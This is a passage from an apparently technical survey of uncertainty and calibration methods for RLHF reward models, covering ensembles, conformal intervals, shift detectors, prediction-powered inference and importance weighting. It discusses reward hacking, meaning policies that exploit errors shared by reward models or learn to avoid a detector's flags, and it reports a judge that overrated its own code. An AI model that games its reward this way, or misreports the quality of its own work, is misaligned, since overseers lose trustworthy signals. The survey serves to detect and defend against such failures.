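The paper reports similar calibration across methods for two starting models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with an ECE below 0.1 and a corresponding error for the bounds below 0.01. The error for the bounds counts only bounds on the wrong side of the observed rate, so a model that always gave the range 0% to 100% would have a bounds error of zero.

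*RewardUQ* did not test the methods inside reinforcement learning because choices about the training algorithm would make the results harder to interpret. But it used response pairs from RewardBench, which were not selected to include responses that the tested reward models score too high. A method could therefore rank uncertainty well on these pairs and still miss the errors that a policy finds during reinforcement learning.

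### Errors that every ensemble member shares

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) review the main earlier tests of ensembles under optimization. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. showed that ensembles often reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein et al. also found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before training on preferences. Even then, all members shared some errors, which optimization could still exploit.

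Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each member's score is the true quality plus an error c that all members share and an independent error u of its own. For J members with equal error variances,

- variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

An ensemble might have four members, each with an error variance of 1. If 0.9 of that variance is shared, the average score has an error variance of 0.925 and the expected disagreement is 0.075. If only 0.1 is shared, the error variance is 0.325 and the expected disagreement is 0.675. The second ensemble has nine times as much disagreement but about a third of the error variance.

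A better formula for disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share. If three members score a response 7.8, 8.0 and 8.2, its true quality could be 8, with small errors in both directions. It could also be 3, with every member about 5 too high. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores cannot identify a shared error without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

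Biased labels are one likely source of shared errors. Reward models trained on the labels in the muscle example would all learn to favor responses that agree with the user's false belief.

In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, averaging four judges reduced the error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. But they had to measure errors against another reward model. When only that model is wrong, all four judges appear to share an error, and when the judges make the same mistake as the model, the error doesn't show up. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 1.5.

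Another test used grade-school math problems, where a program can check the answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. The best single judge selected a correct answer for 9 problems, the average of five judges for 12, and the average with a penalty for disagreement for 13. The difference between 12 and 13 is well within chance. Averaging clearly reduced how much the selected answers were overrated, but this test shows no separate benefit from using disagreement as a warning.

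Evidence on using disagreement to choose which pairs to label is mixed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Asghari and colleagues' system chose pairs by disagreement and needed fewer labels, but it also changed how often the models updated, so disagreement may not explain the whole improvement.

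### Prediction intervals and their guarantee

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would get. For the 90% quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for each point by which the rating exceeds the prediction and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The median serves as the score, and the distance between high and low quantiles indicates uncertainty.

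These quantiles can be wrong, so the method corrects them with conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to decide how wide the intervals must be. The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into ranges, and each interval is the narrowest block of a given number of neighboring ranges. For each held-out rating, the method finds the smallest number of ranges whose block contains the rating. With 999 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, it uses the 900th smallest of these numbers for every new response.

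The guarantee requires the new rating to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Its count is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval contains it at least 90% of the time. An inaccurate reward model would make the intervals wider but would not weaken this guarantee.

Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because the policy writes responses that the held-out set rarely or never contained. If the intervals always miss the ratings for one kind of response, and training raises its share of responses from 0.1% to 30%, coverage falls from 90% to about 63%. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual input, but the proof assumes unlimited held-out data from the same distribution and quantile estimates that become exact.

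The width of an interval can also reflect either disagreement among people or the way the network extrapolates. People may disagree about a response, which makes the interval wide even if the input is familiar. For an unfamiliar input, the network extrapolates its quantiles just as it would a single score, and the resulting interval can be narrow.

To test the method, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the mean squared error of the predicted ratings.

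| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Best other method | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Their method had the lowest error on all three datasets, though only by a small margin on the first two. Each method made its own predictions and chose its own half of the ratings, so a low error can come from better predictions or from choosing easier ratings, as well as from better estimates of uncertainty.

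The paper also proposes a way to use the intervals in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that writes several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above the group's average. In its illustration, a bloated response gets a score of 20 and a good one gets 8. The group average is 9, so training would encourage the bloated response and discourage the good one. The proposed method multiplies each response's reward by

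signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval. The signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise.

This reduces the influence of the bloated response but does not fully solve the problem. The group's variance is about 44. If the noise variance is 100 for the bloated response and 4 for each of the other three, the signal variance is 16. The bloated response's reward falls from 1.66 to 0.38, but the good response's stays negative, going from −0.15 to −0.20, because the method still compares it with the unweighted average of 9. The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments cover only fixed datasets. According to the limitations section, broader tests of reinforcement learning remain future work, and severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

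A process reward model scores a partial solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. Researchers can measure that likelihood without people by having a language model finish the solution many times. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) fitted a correction to such scores on part of a standard set of math problems, then tested it on harder competition problems. The correction substantially improved calibration on both sets, provided that the original model already ranked solutions reliably. A correction can therefore carry over to harder problems in the same field, which is encouraging, though nobody had optimized those solutions against the corrected scores.

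### Unusual inputs and wrong scores

Distance is only useful as a warning if unusual inputs are also the ones the model judges badly. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prior-fitted networks, which are amortized predictors for tables of data. These networks train on millions of synthetic datasets, then read a new labeled table and predict labels for further rows in a single pass. The paper compared its own detector, CALD, with 15 existing ones on 14 changes in the data, some harmful and some not.

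CALD briefly retrains the network's final layers to contradict its predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small labeled set of familiar examples. These goals conflict if the new batch is also familiar, but are easier to meet together if it occupies a different part of the embedding space. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the loss on the labeled set is unusually low. The table shows how often CALD and Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm for seven of the changes.

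| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Mahalanobis distance | CALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 points | 100% | 0% |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 95% | 100% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 100% | 3% |
| CivilComments | −7.4 | 32% | 99% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | 18% | 99% |
| Covertype | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

On Adult Income, Mahalanobis distance raised an alarm every time even though accuracy had improved. On Waterbirds, it missed most batches despite a large drop in accuracy. CALD did much better in most of these cases, but it too raised constant false alarms on Bank Marketing. These results are for one of the two networks tested, and CALD did much worse on several datasets with the other. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate using known examples of shifted data, although a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

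Reward models could fail in the same two ways. They could flag a poem for its unusual layout even though it may be easy to judge, and fail to flag a fluent answer with one false claim because it looks like thousands of correct answers in the training data.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced false alarms by requiring a drop in the network's confidence as well. With a fixed learning rate on one network, the average share of harmless changes that raised no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while the share of harmful changes detected fell only from 80% to 77%. Combining distance and uncertainty might help reward models too, but only if confidence falls when the scores become wrong. Otherwise, a reward model's confidence in an overrated response would suppress a correct alarm.

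### When the correct verdict changes

Some errors cannot be detected from the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by changing the correct labels while keeping the inputs the same. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on ten datasets. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a changed batch looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. On nine of the ten datasets, AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value when the labels were unchanged. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 98 points and AUROC stayed at 0.56. The exception was Covertype, where drawing the test batches had also slightly altered the inputs.

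A test without labels cannot detect a change in the correct judgment of an input, because it calculates its result from the inputs and the network, and both stay the same. For example, if new research overturns a medical recommendation, a reward model still gives a response with the old advice the same embedding, ensemble scores and prediction interval, even though people should now judge it differently. Only new labels, or another source of information about the correct answer, can reveal the error.

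A target gap is undetectable for the same reason, even if nothing changes over time. If labelers preferred confident errors from the start, those errors are familiar inputs with consistent labels. Distance and uncertainty can help find amortization errors, especially on inputs that the training data do not cover, but they cannot show that the training labels were right.

### Testing a detector during optimization

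A convincing test would run a detector while a policy trains against the reward model. Developers would set the alarm threshold in advance, sample responses at several stages of training, and have people judge both flagged and unflagged responses. The unflagged responses matter most because any errors among them are ones the detector missed.

Suppose the reward model overrates 30% of the policy's responses late in training. If the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, overrated responses make up only about 8% of the unflagged ones. If its flags are unrelated to the errors, the share stays at 30%. A few hundred carefully judged responses would be enough to tell these two cases apart.

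The detector should also do better than flagging the longest responses or those least probable under the starting model. If developers lower the rewards of flagged responses, the policy will learn to avoid being flagged as well as to score highly, so the detector has to be tested with that penalty applied. It would be worth using if people preferred the responses of a policy trained with it to those of a policy trained without it at the same KL divergence, and if the unflagged responses remained reliable as training continued.

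## Can a simulated judge replace human labels in these checks?

Checks such as simulation-based calibration are easy to run because a simulator can always produce another throw along with its true angle. Nobody has a simulator that takes a response's true quality and returns the choices people would make, so testing a reward model by slice, or testing a detector during optimization, means paying people to judge. Developers can try to avoid this expense by using a model in place of people, or they can get more information from a small number of human labels.

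### Gold reward models

The closest thing to a simulated judge is the gold reward model that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to study overoptimization. It can score any response, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns those scores into exact preference rates, so developers can calculate the proxy reward model's error on any pair with no sampling noise. They can also generate thousands of examples of a rare kind of input.

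A simulated judge is a good way to test a fitting procedure, because it shows whether a network of a certain size, trained on a certain number of comparisons, can recover the preferences of a known judge. It can't reveal a target gap, because the gold model's scores define the truth. If the gold model favors responses that agree with a user's mistake, a proxy that learns the same preference will look perfect.

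The two models can also share errors that make the proxy look better than it is. Suppose each model's score is the true quality plus an error, p for the proxy and g for the gold model. The measured error is p − g, and its variance is

Var(p) + Var(g) − 2 Cov(p, g).

If the proxy's and the gold model's errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the measured variance is 0.4, less than half the proxy's real error variance. If the errors are independent, the measured variance is 2, and the proxy looks worse than it is. A positive correlation is more likely, because the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and the two often start from similar language models.

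*Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version of simulation-based calibration for variational inference and warns that it doesn't cover real data that the assumed model represents poorly. The paper recommends reading the results conservatively, since a method that fails the check will not perform well on the assumed model, but a method that passes may still do badly on real data. The same caution applies to gold models. A training method that cannot recover a gold model's preferences will probably do no better with people's, which are less consistent, but a method that succeeds with a gold model may still do badly with people.

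Developers can also check the gold model. Deistler and colleagues recommend testing, before training any network, whether the real data fall within the range of the simulations. For a gold model, this means comparing its simulated choices with a few hundred human ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's labels had no noise, so two of their simulated labelers would always agree, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

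### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares data simulated from a fitted model with the real data. For the thrown ball, researchers draw angles from the posterior for 13 meters, simulate a throw at each, and check whether the balls land near 13 meters. According to Deistler and colleagues, a failure points to too little training data or a wrong simulator. Passing proves less, because a posterior concentrated entirely on the best angle might also pass. A simulator with no headwind might pass too, since it can produce throws of 13 meters from the wrong angle.

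The method transfers only weakly to reward models. A reward model returns a score, and developers cannot turn that score back into a response to compare with the original. They can only simulate which of two responses a person would choose. When each pair has only one label, comparing simulated and real choices is an ordinary calibration check.

Patterns across several labels are more informative. In the earlier cycle, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, but the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair. If the responses appear in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the model looks calibrated. But if three different people each judge one of the three pairs, the model predicts that their choices will form a cycle 25% of the time, while the actual rate is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. With 100 such sets of three responses, the difference is nearly three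 standard errors.

This check takes only 300 labels and can expose an approximation gap that calibration misses. It requires people to judge the pairs separately, because a labeler who ranks all the responses at once cannot produce a cycle. Like any check against labels of the same kind, it cannot detect a target gap.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

Fresh human labels can reveal a target gap if people judge more carefully than the original labelers did, with more time or with tools for checking facts. Such labels are expensive, so developers need to get by with few of them. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of trusted labels with a model's predictions for many more cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

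average prediction on the N unlabeled cases − average of (prediction − label) on the n labeled cases.

The second term measures the model's bias and removes it. The standard error is

√(variance of (prediction − label)/n + variance of predictions/N).

Suppose developers want to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to an old policy's. A reward model predicts an average of 68% over 10,000 prompts. On another 400 prompts, the reward model predicts 67%, but people choose the new policy's response only 59% of the time. The bias is 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the predictions and 0.39 for the differences between predictions and labels, the standard error is √(0.39²/400 + 0.30²/10,000), or about 2 points.

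| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 68% | 67.4–68.6% |
| 400 human labels alone | 59% | 54.2–63.8% |
| Both combined | 60% | 56.1–63.9% |

Using the reward model's scores alone gives the narrowest interval, but centers it on the wrong value. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found this in machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. They sampled from six datasets in which every translation already had a human score, so they knew the true difference between any two translation systems. With one language-model judge, 95% intervals based only on the judge's scores contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based only on human scores.

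Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that when there are many more unlabeled cases than labeled ones, the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between the predictions and the labels. The example above assumes a correlation of 0.6, so the reward model saves roughly a third of the labels. Saving 90% would require a correlation of about 0.95.

A poor judge can make the basic estimate worse than human labels alone. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard error in the example would rise from 2.5 points for the labels alone to 2.8. The remedy is to multiply every prediction by

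λ = Cov(label, prediction)/[(1 + n/N) × Var(prediction)].

Here λ would be about 0.16, so the estimate would give the judge's scores little weight. With the best λ, the combined estimate is never less precise than labels alone. In practice, developers have to estimate λ from the same few labels. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi's simulations, the standard significance test could produce too many false positives when labels were scarce. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences between systems, was more reliable. They also recommend comparing both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

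*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels a study needs. Basic prediction-powered inference assumes the predictor was trained on other data, because a predictor tested on its own training labels would look too accurate. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers cases where the same labels have to train the predictor and correct it, and its method gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training.

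*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) presents a method for choosing which cases to label instead of sampling them uniformly. Developers could use it to label more of the responses that a detector flags. If they label half of the flagged responses and 2% of the rest, they count each label on a flagged response twice and each label on an unflagged response 50 times. This weighting keeps the average unbiased even if the detector is useless.

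Prediction-powered inference is the best of these substitutes for estimating a policy's average quality. It doesn't correct the scores of individual responses, so it can't fix the reward used in training. Because its estimate is an average, it can also hide rare failures. The labeled responses have to come from the policy under test.

### Testing the correction under each new policy

Collecting hundreds of labels for every new policy is expensive, so developers would like to reuse a correction fitted on an earlier one. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a test of whether reusing it is safe. They first fit a function f that converts a cheap judge's score into the expected score from a trusted judge, which they call the oracle. The function can also account for response length, because language-model judges often favor long responses. For a new policy, they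 generate fresh responses, score them with the cheap judge and average the converted scores.

The residual is the oracle's score minus the converted score. For any policy,

true average − estimated average = average residual.

The estimate is therefore unbiased exactly when the average residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing this with 50 to 200 oracle labels from each new policy. If the test fails, developers should refit f or stop reporting absolute scores for that policy.

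The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. Five policies responded to each prompt. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and the others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a policy told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the oracle.

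The function fitted on the base policy passed the test for three of the other policies. It failed for the unhelpful one, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the converted scores were far too high. Intervals based on the cheap judge's raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals based on the converted scores contained it about 95% of the time when they included the uncertainty in f, but only 15% to 52% of the time when f was treated as exact.

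The method also ranked pairs of policies correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 91% for the raw scores. With oracle labels for 5% of the base policy's responses, it reached 99% on the full set of prompts at a cost of $4.05, versus $55 to have the oracle score everything. The $4.05 covers about 250 oracle labels but not the tests on new policies. Testing four new policies with 50 to 200 labels each would add 200 to 800 more labels, which matters if the oracle is a person.

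In this experiment, GPT-5 supplied the gold labels in place of people. Both judges came from OpenAI, so they may have shared errors that the residuals could not show. In the paper's one test with an independent standard, GPT-4o-mini scored its own code, and unit tests determined whether the code worked. The average residual was −0.065, a significant result that indicates the model overrated its own work.

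Passing the test is also weak evidence when there are few labels. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and we correct for testing four policies, a test with 100 labels would miss a true bias of 0.05 about half the time. Detecting a bias of 0.02 with 80% probability would take about 1,100 labels.

Still, the test suits reward models because it measures the error that optimization makes worse. Developers could convert reward scores into expected human ratings, then label 200 responses at several stages of training. If 5% of the responses have a flaw that raises the converted score by 0.5, the average residual is −0.025, which 200 labels would often miss. If 30% have it, the average is −0.15, about seven standard errors from zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter version that tests each tenth of the score range separately. For a reward model, the highest-scoring tenth needs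 the most labels because overrated responses collect there.

### Moving a judge to a new kind of task

A correction can also fail when the prompts change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studied language-model judges that state the probability that an answer is correct. Temperature scaling, a common way to improve such probabilities, divides their log odds by a number T fitted to labeled examples. With T = 3, a stated 95% becomes 73%. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a slope and adds a shift.

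The study covered eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarization, with 40 questions in each. Two small language models wrote the answers, and 13 judges scored them. For each of 1,176 combinations of judge, answer writer and pair of domains, Afrin and Shihab fitted an adjustment on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 from the second. The second domain's remaining 16 questions supplied a small set of fresh labels. The table covers the main group of eight judges. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged 0.414 before any adjustment.

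| Adjustment | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new domain gave the best result, though the advantage over pooling seven other domains was small compared with the uncertainty. Stronger judges benefited less from adjustments fitted on other domains. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another domain made the Brier score (lower is better) slightly worse on average, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it raised the score by 0.052. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain instead lowered Claude's score by the same amount.

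The difference in accuracy between the two domains did not reliably predict these failures. Its correlation with the change in Brier score from Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 with the second answer writer. The paper gives an example of how calibration can fail even when accuracy stays the same. A perfectly calibrated judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. In a new domain, the answers it rates at 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those it rates at 75% are correct 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but every probability in the new domain is wrong by 50 points.

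The same example would pass Landesberg and Narayan's test even though its probabilities are wrong, because the errors cancel and the average residual is zero. Failing the test does prove that the probabilities are wrong, because Afrin and Shihab prove that the average calibration error is at least as large as the absolute average residual. They also developed a formal test that uses accuracy differences to decide whether to reject an adjustment. It made no false rejections in simulations, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the harmful cases.

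The correct answers came mostly from fixed rules and unit tests, and none came from human labels. The results therefore show how a judge's errors change between tasks with checkable answers, but the errors may change differently when the judge predicts human preferences. Collecting a few labels from the new domain is still sound advice, since it costs very little.

### Reusing old labels

Developers often have thousands of labels on responses from an earlier policy. Importance weighting can use them to estimate how people would rate a new one. Each old response gets the weight

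w = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x),

where π is the new policy and π₀ is the one that wrote the response. Suppose people like 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones, and the old policy writes short answers 75% of the time. If the new policy does so half the time, short answers get a weight of 2/3 and long ones a weight of 2. The weighted average falls from 70% to 60%, which is correct for the new policy. This assumes that people's judgment of a given response hasn't changed.

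A developer with access to both models can calculate both probabilities, so the weights require no new labels. But a few responses may get almost all the weight, which reduces the effective number of labels, (Σw)²/Σw². In best-of-n selection, a response that scores higher than a fraction u of the starting model's responses has weight n × u^(n−1), which is at most n. The weights in reinforcement learning have no such limit. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, the effective share of the labels is e^(−2 × KL).

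| KL divergence | Effective labels out of 10,000, best-of-n | Effective labels out of 10,000, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 nats (best of 8) | 2,300 | 900 |
| 5.2 nats (best of 512) | 39 | fewer than 1 |

The Pareto-k diagnostic tests whether the largest weights are too extreme for the average to be reliable. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, which would be the top 300 of 10,000. A higher fitted value of k means that large weights become rare more slowly as their size increases. Among very large weights, doubling the size makes a weight about a quarter as common when k is 0.5 and about half as common when k is 1.

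Yao and colleagues use k to compare a variational approximation with the true posterior. *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates* (Vehtari, 2022) presents it as a general tool for importance sampling, so it should also apply to the ratio of two policies. When k is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate is still usable if developers replace the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve. Above 0.7, developers should not reuse the labels, because the error shrinks too slowly for any realistic number of them.

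Landesberg and Narayan's results support applying this rule to language models. They report a related measure of the weights' tails, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.9 for the copy of the base policy and between 1.8 and 7.7 for the other three policies. All four values exceed the rule's limit of 0.7, so the base policy's labels could not be reused for any of them. The copy should have had a weight of 1 for every response, so part of the problem was that the service hosting the models returned inaccurate probabilities. A developer running both models directly could probably compute them more accurately.

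Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective number of labels to between 82% and 99% of the total. The weighted estimates still ranked policies correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. Smoothing raises the effective number of labels without adding any responses of the kind the new policy writes, so developers should calculate k from the raw weights.

The estimate can be wrong even when k on the raw weights is low. Suppose a flawed response makes up one in 10,000 of the old policy's responses and 30% of the new policy's. A sample of 1,000 responses from the old policy has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, every sampled response has a weight of about 0.7, k stays low, and the estimate leaves out 30% of the new policy's responses. Developers can detect the problem from the average weight, which should be 1 but is only about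 0.7. They can also sample responses from the new policy and check how probable they were under the old one.

A low k also doesn't mean that the two distributions are close in other respects. In an example from *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019), an approximation with a k of 0.40 was less accurate than one with a k of 0.55. The paper uses k only to decide whether importance sampling is safe.

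Afrin and Shihab tested importance weighting between domains. Weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 on data they constructed to have enough overlap. Between real domains, a classifier could tell almost perfectly which domain a question came from, and weighting made no difference. Reusing old labels is therefore reasonable for best-of-n selection with a small n, or very early in reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies were 14 and 18 nats from their starting point, so judging policies like those requires new labels.

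## Does more effort on a single case close the gap?

If a reward model is wrong because it shares one network across all inputs, extra work on a single response should correct the error. In statistics this often works, because an optimizer or MCMC can improve the network's answer for one dataset without new data. For a reward model, developers can have a language model reason about the response for longer or ask people to judge it again.

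### Refining the network's answer

Semi-amortized inference starts from the network's answer and then optimizes it for one input. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, do this in three steps:

1. The encoder takes an input and returns a mean and variance for each hidden number.
2. An optimizer adjusts those means and variances for 10 or 20 steps, raising the evidence lower bound for that input alone.
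3. Training updates the decoder using the refined values, and updates the encoder so that its starting values lead to better refined ones.

They first tested the method on short artificial sequences with a fixed decoder, for which they could estimate the lowest achievable loss. An ordinary encoder's loss was 2.14 nats above that minimum. Twenty optimization steps from a random start did worse, at 2.70 nats above it. Training an encoder together with 20 steps of refinement reduced the gap to 0.50 nats, about three-quarters less than the ordinary encoder's.

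The gains were smaller on real text, where the decoder also had to be learned. On a set of Yahoo questions and answers, perplexity (roughly, how many words the model is choosing between) fell from 62.5 to 60.4. Most of this gain came from training with refinement. When Kim and colleagues took an ordinary autoencoder, discarded its encoder and optimized separately for each text over 40 steps, perplexity fell only from 62.7 to 62.3. Running more steps than the model had used in training did not help further.

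Refinement addresses only the amortization gap and leaves the approximation gap as it was.

*Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) used the intermediate answers from the refinement steps as well as the last one, which consistently improved training. *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders* (2020) replaced the refinement with a richer encoder that needs only one pass, and reports better results than semi-amortized methods on several benchmarks. More work per input and a better shared network can therefore substitute for each other, as we would expect if both reduce the same error.

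### Escalating only the doubtful cases

Most inputs don't need refinement. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, reserve the slow methods for datasets on which the fast answer looks doubtful. They first check the network on simulated data, then put each real dataset through up to three steps:

1. The network draws 2,000 samples from its posterior. The workflow accepts them if the dataset's Mahalanobis distance from the training simulations is below the 95th percentile of the simulations' own distances.
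2. Otherwise, it gives each sample a weight equal to likelihood × prior, divided by the density the network assigned to it. It smooths the largest weights and accepts the result if Pareto-k is at most 0.7.
3. Otherwise, it runs 2,048 short MCMC chains, starting from the network's samples, and accepts the result if the chains agree closely enough.

The table shows how many datasets each step accepted. The last column estimates how long MCMC would have taken on all of them.

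| | Datasets | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Unresolved | Workflow | MCMC only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 min | 85 min |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

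The workflow was between 5 and 120 times faster than MCMC alone. The speedup was smallest for extreme values, where nearly half the datasets failed the first check because Li and colleagues had deliberately made the test data more varied than the training data. In the study of human decisions, fewer than 5% of the datasets reached MCMC, but they took 80% of the time.

False alarms added little computing time here. All the regression datasets came from the training distribution, and the network's answers for the 481 rejected ones looked good. Step 2 processed all 481 in 24 seconds. A missed error is more serious because the workflow stops at step 1 and returns the bad answer. Li and colleagues found poor posteriors for some datasets close to the training data, and they recommend sending every dataset to step 2 when accuracy matters most.

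Steps 2 and 3 both depend on a likelihood that a computer can evaluate. That likelihood comes from the statistical model, not the network, so it can reveal the network's mistakes. It also defines the slow method's target, the posterior of the assumed model. A reward model has no equivalent of these steps, because human judgment has no known likelihood.

### Judging the same response several times

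An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model can write a different critique on each attempt. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes criteria suited to the prompt, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. To use more computation, the system repeats this process and adds up the scores. In a filtered version, a second reward model rates the critiques, and the system adds up the scores from only the better half.

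The average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one judgment to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Going from eight to 32 took four times as much computation and added only 0.4 points. Filtering raised the averages to 72.0 with eight judgments and 72.8 with 32.

The results behind these averages vary widely between domains. The next table covers tasks with checkable answers. Each test offers two responses, so guessing scores 50% on average. The standard reward model started from the same language model and trained on comparable data.

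| Accuracy (%) | One judgment | 32 judgments | 32, filtered | Standard reward model | One judgment, with the correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 64.8 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 98.2 |
| Math | 68.8 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 97.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 99.8 |
| Code | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 68.8 | 86.6 |
| Following instructions | 59.8 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 75.9 |

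On code, DeepSeek-GRM scored at about chance level, and combining 32 of its judgments did not help. The standard reward model did much better in a single pass. The high scores in the last column are unsurprising, since supplying the correct answer nearly determines the verdict, but they show that the model lacked information that repetition could not provide.

Repeating a judgment improves accuracy only up to a point. Suppose a judge picks the better response 80% of the time on 70% of pairs, and 20% of the time on the other 30%. A single judgment is right 62% of the time overall, and a majority vote of nine is right 69% of the time. No number of votes will exceed 70%, because on the other 30% of pairs more votes make the wrong verdict more likely. Voting estimates the judge's usual verdict, just as drawing more samples from an amortized network's posterior gives a more precise picture of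 that posterior without bringing it closer to the true one.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges rank responses by whether they follow instructions, found the same leveling off. Voting helped every model tested, but going beyond seven votes added little.

### Reasoning for longer

Longer reasoning can do more than voting, because a judge that works through a proof may find an error it would otherwise miss. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by running the same Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most in math and coding, but in safety and general knowledge it helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. The benefit shrank as models grew, since larger ones already judged well without it. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped when a verdict required checking steps, was redundant when the better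 response was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

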